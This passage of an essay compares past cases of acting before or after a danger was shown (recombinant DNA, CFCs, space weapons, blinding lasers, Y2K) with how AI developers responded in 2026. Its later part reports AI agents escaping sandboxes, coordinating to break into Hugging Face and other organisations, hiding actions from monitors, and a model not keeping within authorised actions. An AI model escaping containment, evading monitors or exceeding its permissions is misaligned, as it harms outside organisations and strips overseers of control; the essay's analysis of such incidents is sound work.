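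Observers' expectations of the technology seem to have decided whether a demonstration led to more building or more caution. A government without aircraft or rockets might lose a war to one that had them. No government expected to gain much from cloned people, and most voters found the idea repugnant. Hiroshima led to plans for control as well as an arms race, and powerful AI could easily do the same, since it offers an advantage over rivals and frightens people. These cases give no reason to assume that a more impressive demonstration would produce more caution, because in three of the five the demonstration encouraged people to build more.

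The changes lasted longest when they created an organisation with its own staff or a criminal offence with its own penalty. Beliefs changed less. Army leaders who had bought an aeroplane still saw it as a tool for scouting, and admirals who had watched a battleship sink still planned their fleets around battleships.

These events are famous because they had consequences, which makes demonstrations look more effective than they are. Suppose that 10 out of 100 demonstrations change policy, and that historians remember 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Half of the remembered demonstrations would have changed policy, compared with 10% of all demonstrations. Most people have forgotten the Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the lambs Megan and Morag, even though specialists could have learned nearly as much from them as from Sputnik and Dolly.

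## Rules agreed before a danger had been shown

Scientists and governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it was known to have harmed anyone. If they can do this reliably, the world doesn't need to see a danger demonstrated before preparing for it. Such precautions are easier to forget than demonstrations, because historians can't write about an accident that a rule prevented. Five likely examples are early genetic engineering, the ozone layer, nuclear weapons in orbit, blinding lasers and the year-2000 computer problem, though all five are less clear-cut than people usually remember.

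### A pause in genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can make human cells cancerous in the laboratory, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan and objected. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he backed down.

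In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made gene splicing much easier. Berg began to get calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and who had not thought about the risks.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the following July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that some worthwhile research might never happen. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist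 observed the moratorium.

No one had recorded an accident with recombinant DNA, but Britain had recently had a warning of sorts from a laboratory accident with a different germ. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people. Public support for the moratorium was stronger in Britain than in the United States, and the British Medical Research Council went further than Berg had asked and essentially banned the experiments.

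In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how research could resume. They got stuck because nobody could measure the risks. Berg later said the debate changed when someone suggested grading experiments by estimated danger and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience".

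In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research go ahead behind suitable barriers. They wanted a few experiments to wait, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For riskier experiments, scientists had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

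The moratorium was short, lasting either seven months or about two years depending on the source. Distillations reports that federally funded work resumed under interim rules the day after the conference, while Peterson dates the resumption to the guidelines. Scientists also had a selfish reason to accept limits, as some feared that governments would ban the research altogether if scientists did not take the hazards seriously in public.

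### Was the alarm about recombinant DNA mistaken?

James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. By 1977 he thought the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". In February 1978 Berg drafted but never published an update reporting that scientists had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed the guidelines that year. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised version suggested that people who wanted special precautions should bear the burden of proof. In 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

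The 250 studies were weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If each had carried a 1% chance of causing harm, there would have been only an 8% chance of seeing none (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). But at a 0.1% chance per study, the researchers would probably have seen no harm (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), and a risk of one in a thousand is large if the harm is an epidemic. The researchers had also done many of the studies under the precautions being questioned. Better evidence came from workshops in 1977 and 1978, where specialists reviewed what the altered bacteria could do and mostly concluded that the worst fears would not come true.

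Watson was probably right about the hazard, but the pause was still reasonable. In 1974 nobody knew how the bacteria would behave, and finding out was worth a delay of months. The scientists also started with strict limits and loosened them as evidence arrived, which reversed the order of gradual deployment.

Other critics thought the agenda was too narrow. The organisers ruled out any discussion of biological weapons, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent three scientists to the meeting, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because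 they wanted the meeting to support voluntary controls run by the NIH. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly argues that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any specific rule.

Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because society should decide that. I think this criticism is stronger than Watson's. One reason the scientists agreed quickly is that they considered only accidents by people who were trying to be careful. So although the meeting was a good way to set laboratory rules, it was a poor way to decide what the technology should be used for.

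### The ozone layer before the hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs were popular because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

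Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is intact at the end, so it can destroy thousands more molecules of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

No one had yet measured a loss of ozone from CFCs. But other scientists could check the theory piece by piece, by timing the reactions in a laboratory and looking for the predicted chemicals in the stratosphere.

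| Date | Event | What people knew about ozone loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | A prediction |
| January 1978 | Sweden bans CFC aerosols | A prediction with growing support |
| March 1978 | The US bans most CFC aerosols | The same |
| March 1985 | Countries sign the Vienna Convention | The same |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | A large seasonal loss, cause disputed |
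| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol | The same |
| March 1988 | Scientists establish that CFCs cause the hole | Cause established |

Some companies acted before governments did. SC Johnson says it stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, when its chief executive would say only that the ozone-depletion hypothesis "may be possible".

The American ban of 1978 on CFCs in aerosols acted on a theory that was still in doubt, but it was also fairly cheap for manufacturers to follow. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the plan with two other agencies, it said the ban would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the country each year. Most of the rest already used other propellants, so manufacturers could copy products already on sale. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. In *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon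 Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), the Environmental Protection Agency expected a decision about them the following year. Instead, companies found thousands of new uses for CFCs during the 1980s.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not require them to cut CFCs. It placed no more requirements on chemical factories than the Chernobyl conventions later placed on reactors. Two months after countries signed it, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was falling sharply every spring. People often get this order wrong. AI Impacts, for example, lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery.

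The Montreal Protocol was much more demanding. Its signatories agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Sources differ on whether the danger had been demonstrated by then. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the dangers had "rested on scientific theories rather than on proven facts", and that the treaty was preventive action rather than a response to an event (Benedick (2005)). *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) likewise presents both treaties as examples of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before scientists have settled every doubt. But The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, calls the ozone hole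 a warning shot, because industry had held off regulation for ten years until the hole made the problem urgent.

The Option Space seems closer to the truth about 1987. Benedick is right that nobody had proved what caused the hole, but a frightening loss of ozone can move a government to act before scientists have explained it. Ozone is a clear case of countries acting before a danger had been shown only until May 1985, when the hole was reported. By then, countries had banned some spray cans and agreed to do more research.

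Sources also disagree about whether substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible. The Option Space says that DuPont, the largest producer, switched sides because it already had profitable alternatives. Benedick, quoted in HuffPost, wrote that negotiators set target dates although "the requisite technologies did not yet exist". The accounts are more compatible than they seem. DuPont's chemists had identified promising compounds in the 1970s, but the company had little reason to build factories for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. So the prospect of substitutes made the treaty easier to sign, and the treaty then created a market for them.

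### Weapons in orbit and lasers that blind

When Berg was looking for a precedent for his moratorium, he read the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons into orbit or on the Moon, which nobody had done.

But people had already seen nuclear weapons explode in space. On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and left a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The Soviet Union ran similar tests that autumn. In 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in space, and the UN General Assembly called on all countries to keep them out of orbit. The 1967 treaty made that request binding.

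The superpowers also gave up very little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to maintain and aim than a missile on the ground. Both countries had plenty of missiles, which the treaty still lets them fire through space. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the American government did not treat this as a violation.

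The ban on blinding lasers is similar. In October 1995 governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. No army had used such weapons to blind large numbers of soldiers, but they already existed. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army had developed one that soldiers could attach to a rifle. Armies had also used lasers for years to measure distances, and accidents with them had shown doctors what a beam does to the retina.

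The International Committee of the Red Cross had brought experts together from 1989 and then campaigned for a ban. Nearly everyone has some idea of what it would mean to go blind, which gave the campaign an advantage that people who warn about AI lack. The protocol is also narrow. It lets armies keep lasers for aiming and measuring, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident, as well as weapons that dazzle people temporarily.

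### A deadline that everyone knew

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits. A program that did this would read the year 2000 as 1900 and might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old (00 − 60). People knew the fault would take effect in 2000, but nobody knew how many programs had it or how badly they would fail.

Engineers could see failures before that date by copying a system, setting the copy's clock forward to January 2000 and checking what broke. Some systems also failed early without being tested, such as card machines in shops that rejected cards expiring in 2000. So the year-2000 problem is the least convincing example of preparing without a demonstration. Because engineers could stage a demonstration on the system their employer depended on, it was hard to raise the usual objection that the set-up was artificial.

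By common estimates, governments and companies spent about $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion or more worldwide, though this includes new computers that some companies would have bought anyway. When the date came, little went wrong. In one of the more serious failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

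People have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared much less and had no disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued that organisations should have left most systems until they failed, then repaired them. Defenders reply that countries that started late relied less on computers and benefited from fixes that software companies had made for everyone. Both arguments seem partly right to me. It was sensible to check banks and power stations in advance, because a failure there could spread faster than anyone could fix it, but waiting would have been fine for a lot of office equipment.

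### Why successful preparation is hard to prove

The argument about the year 2000 is hard to settle because people should expect a quiet day whether the danger was false or the preparation worked. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, thorough preparation has a 95% chance of preventing a disaster. After thorough preparation and a quiet New Year's Day, they should lower their estimate only to about 49%. If nobody had prepared, and a real danger had only a 10% chance of passing without a disaster, the same quiet day should lower their estimate to about 9%.

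The better preparation works, the harder it is to tell from the outcome whether it was needed. The most informative cases are therefore the ones where people didn't prepare, which is why sceptics talk so much about Italy. This problem helps explain why, as Healy and Malhotra found, politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. It also makes bad precautions hard to identify, because anyone who spends money on an imaginary danger can claim success when nothing happens.

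The same problem affects the ozone treaties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Ozone* that the Montreal Protocol is not preventing skin cancers or damage to ecosystems because these harms were never happening. It cites American figures in which the rise in melanoma levelled off during the supposed crisis. But these cancers can take decades to develop, and the treaty was mostly meant to prevent later and much larger losses of ozone, so steady cancer rates are what one would expect if it was working.

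There is better evidence for the ozone treaties than for the year-2000 spending. Scientists had tested the chemistry, so they could estimate what would have happened without a treaty. NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing, and it lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. Programmers had no comparable model of the whole economy. Their best evidence was a list of the faults they had fixed and what each would have done, but many organisations never published one.

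### What stood in for a demonstration

| Case | What people had seen | What they had not seen | What helped them act anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Gene splicing; a smallpox escape | Harm from spliced DNA | A small profession with one main source of money |
| Ozone, before May 1985 | CFCs in daily use | Loss of ozone from CFCs | Testable chemistry; other propellants on sale |
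| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear explosions in space | A bomb kept in orbit | Little military value |
| Blinding lasers | Prototypes; accidental injuries | Deliberate blinding on a large scale | A familiar harm; a narrow ban |
| Year 2000 | Failures in tests and some early ones | Widespread failure | A fixed date; tests on the actual systems |

In all five cases the underlying technology already existed. The cases are therefore good evidence that people can act before a danger has been shown, but much weaker evidence that they can prepare for a technology nobody has built. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is still the better example of such preparation, but it led to a weapon rather than a restriction.

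Researchers have only part of a testable theory for AI. Evaluators can measure what a model does now, but researchers who disagree about whether people could lose control of AI have no equivalent of the two ozone reactions to check. Programmers in 1999 could set a computer's clock forward to see how it would handle the year 2000, but evaluators can only test the models they have, and they can't turn today's model into next year's.

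The professional community is small in one way, since only a few chief executives run the frontier developers. Luis Campos, a historian who organised a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Distillations that the AI debate resembles the earlier one because people again face a powerful and possibly hazardous technology before experts agree about it. But Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach works only in a truly new field, with few scientists and no commercial interests. Most of the American scientists of 1974 depended on the NIH for money and had nothing to sell. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. Frontier developers already have billions of dollars in revenue to protect.

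Human-level AI has no fixed arrival date either. Expert forecasts differ by decades, so anyone who would rather not pay for preparation can choose a late forecast.

A developer gives up relatively little by testing a model before release or reporting an accident, but a great deal by stopping work on a better model while its rivals continue. The five cases suggest that governments and companies could agree on the less demanding measures without waiting for a disaster. They give much less reason to expect early agreement on the more demanding ones, because countries banned CFC spray cans on the basis of a theory but did not agree to cut CFCs in general until after they had seen the ozone hole.

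## How AI developers changed as their systems grew more capable

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers welcomed the experiment. Others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, or complained that they couldn't check its work. By August, two graduate students had announced that they had built their own copy of the full model.

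OpenAI had acted before GPT-2 harmed anyone, but a developer that holds back alone gains only as much time as others need to catch up. The students' copy exposed this problem, which later became much more serious.

By December 2026 there was enough evidence to judge, at least provisionally, Sutskever's predictions that rival developers would cooperate on safety and that all of them would become more cautious.

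### Before the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual test, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

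OpenAI and Anthropic each let a rival publish its weaknesses. This was real cooperation, but it didn't require either company to delay anything. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but still allowed access for safety tests.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it couldn't make a more capable model adequately safe. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

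This is the clearest evidence against Sutskever's prediction of greater caution, since Anthropic weakened its promise as its models grew more capable. It also fits Loewenstein's empathy gap, because Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when stopping was a distant possibility and the company had far less to lose.

But from that same month Anthropic was also holding back its most capable model, Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company kept Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

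In one month, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and began a fairly expensive delay. A developer's published policy seems to be a poor guide to what it will do, and the developer can turn out to be either more or less cautious than the policy suggests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* notes that the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay in the sandbox.

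OpenAI investigated the attack and let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' other activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

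Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from tests meant to be sealed off, and had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Tom's Guide reported in October, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that METR was investigating these cases too. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

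OpenAI announced its own pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on graded problems, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, an OpenAI model not yet released, might reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability.

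The new precautions took a lot of work and delayed OpenAI's research. The company began to monitor much more of its models' tool use, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training used a mistake in the network settings to escape its restricted environment and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the same day. It then had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside, and in some cases escaped from the virtual machines that were supposed to contain them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier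 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

The pause lasted only eleven days, but some of the changes lasted much longer, so the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much a company changed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web that a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) calls an "offline world". It plans to continue until its safeguards justify more access, though Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what would be enough.

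The repairs are also hard for outsiders to check. In October METR and Redwood reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to press reports in late September. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Shelving a finished product probably cost OpenAI more than pausing for 11 days, and it did so because of test results, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

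### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed within hours and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

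Employees had been asking for something similar. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers.

Some cooperation had begun before the public promises. OpenAI's head of global affairs said that September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). That would mean the work started, or at least became regular, after the Hugging Face attack.

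Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent, because a company can be careful with its own models and still think that others don't need to slow down. But it makes the coordination Amodei wanted difficult, since it is harder for other developers to slow down if a large one does not.

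### What happened to the promised evaluators

Anthropic kept most of its promise about evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees can see almost everything Anthropic's own risk team sees, except user data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but it can't stop METR from publishing.

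By the end of November, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and published the results. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is less convincing. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people who assess a developer should have no other significant business with it.

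OpenAI carried out a weaker version of its promise. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access |
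| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch things like deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's assessors are credible organisations doing real investigations, but they can't talk to the company's staff as freely as an ordinary employee can. If someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

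OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo can't publish what an employee told its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo won the right to tell the public when OpenAI declines and to explain how this limits its conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded, rightly it seems, that they fall short of what Altman promised.

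### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), all three call OpenAI's reasons pretexts. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

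Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but gave no details that anyone could check. Perhaps the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI was stricter with them because they were outspoken.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they matter for outside evaluation. Evaluators learn about a company's blind spots partly from employees who are willing to talk, and the three researchers warned that their former colleagues had become more afraid to speak. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would end its relationship with METR. That didn't happen, and METR is one of the four assessors, but the limits on conversations with staff suggest that the researchers were right to worry about access.

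### Six weeks at Anthropic

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

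Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But Tech Trenches objected that no outsider can verify the delay, because only Anthropic saw the original schedule and decides when the work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

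The timing also looks commercially convenient. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the sale.

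The order of events counts against the most cynical explanation, that Anthropic invented the delay to please investors. The company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, which listed it among the risks that might put buyers off. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed. Commercial interest better explains why Anthropic publicised the delay so prominently than why the delay happened.

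### Why the developers became more careful

The main pauses and delays had different triggers:

| Action | When | Reason the company gave | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Hacking ability | Ended |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | Ended |
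| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | Ended, but training stays offline |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | More time needed to meet safety standards | No release announced by mid-November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January or later | A higher standard, with no incident | Continuing |

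Capability best explains the hold on Mythos, because the hold began five months before the attack on Hugging Face and two months before the earliest of Anthropic's own break-ins. Capability may also explain the November delay, but by then Anthropic had spent months dealing with incidents, and its higher standard could easily reflect those incidents even if no particular one prompted the decision.

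At OpenAI, incidents seem to have mattered more. The September pause began on the day a model escaped, and the repairs closed the kinds of gaps that agents had used. Before July, OpenAI already had reason to think its models might be very good at hacking, which is why it was testing them in a sandbox. If that had been enough to change its precautions, the company would have cut its training systems off from the internet earlier. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the Hugging Face incident "showed why we should not rely on sandboxing alone".

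This supports Sutskever's view that people react much more to what they see than to what they know. But OpenAI reacted to something closer to a warning shot than to an impressive display of ability. The two explanations overlap, because weaker agents could not have carried out the attack.

Staff pressure probably helped to produce the September promises. Just before Amodei's first essay, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and issued dire public warnings. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) recounts a late November Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. These worries may have caused Anthropic's delay, but the report can't have, because the delay was already in the October prospectus.

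Amodei has described how staff can also spread caution between companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives developers a commercial reason to be careful, since they compete for the same researchers.

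The effect of legal exposure is harder to separate from that of the incidents that created it. California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit can't have produced the whole arrangement, because Altman made his promise two months earlier and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had appeared on 13 November. But any company whose software has broken into another's systems can expect lawsuits, so OpenAI's lawyers may well have favoured caution since July.

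Political pressure may explain which promises the companies kept, because a deadline that others are monitoring may be harder to abandon than a chief executive's post. OpenAI presented its assessors as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that the leading developers signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord calls for independent assessment but not employee-like access. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

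### How Sutskever's predictions did

Sutskever predicted in 2023 that rivals would cooperate on safety out of self-interest. They have cooperated, but so far mostly in ways that slow nobody down, such as testing each other's models and endorsing similar principles. By early December 2026 they had announced no shared limit on training. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Amodei argued the same day that only a law could make every developer comply, so he evidently does not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough.

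The prediction of greater caution was more accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays and expense they would probably have rejected a year earlier. Many of their employees were frightened by models they worked with every day, so defenders of Sutskever's theory can no longer say that AI doesn't feel powerful to its builders yet. But Sutskever predicted that all the companies would change, and there is much less evidence that Meta and several others did. Anthropic's withdrawn promise and OpenAI's restricted assessors are also hard to reconcile with companies that have become "much more paranoid".

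His looser prediction, that the companies' strategies would converge, is partly true. But the leaders who spoke in November talked mainly about keeping AI under human control, a different goal from building a superintelligence that cares about people or sentient life.

The developers became more careful, but they also became faster. Anthropic's delay did not stop all its progress. Even if it had done so for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the previous year's speed, assuming METR's estimate is right.

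## How the public and governments responded to visible AI

Sutskever predicted that governments and the public would want to do something about AI as it became more visibly powerful. Wanting action doesn't always lead to it, so it helps to distinguish between attention (news, hearings, worried voters), stated intentions (declarations, draft bills, voluntary promises) and binding action (laws, orders, spending). AI has had three very visible moments since 2016: AlphaGo's victories at Go, the release of ChatGPT, and the incidents of 2026.

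### AlphaGo and China's plan

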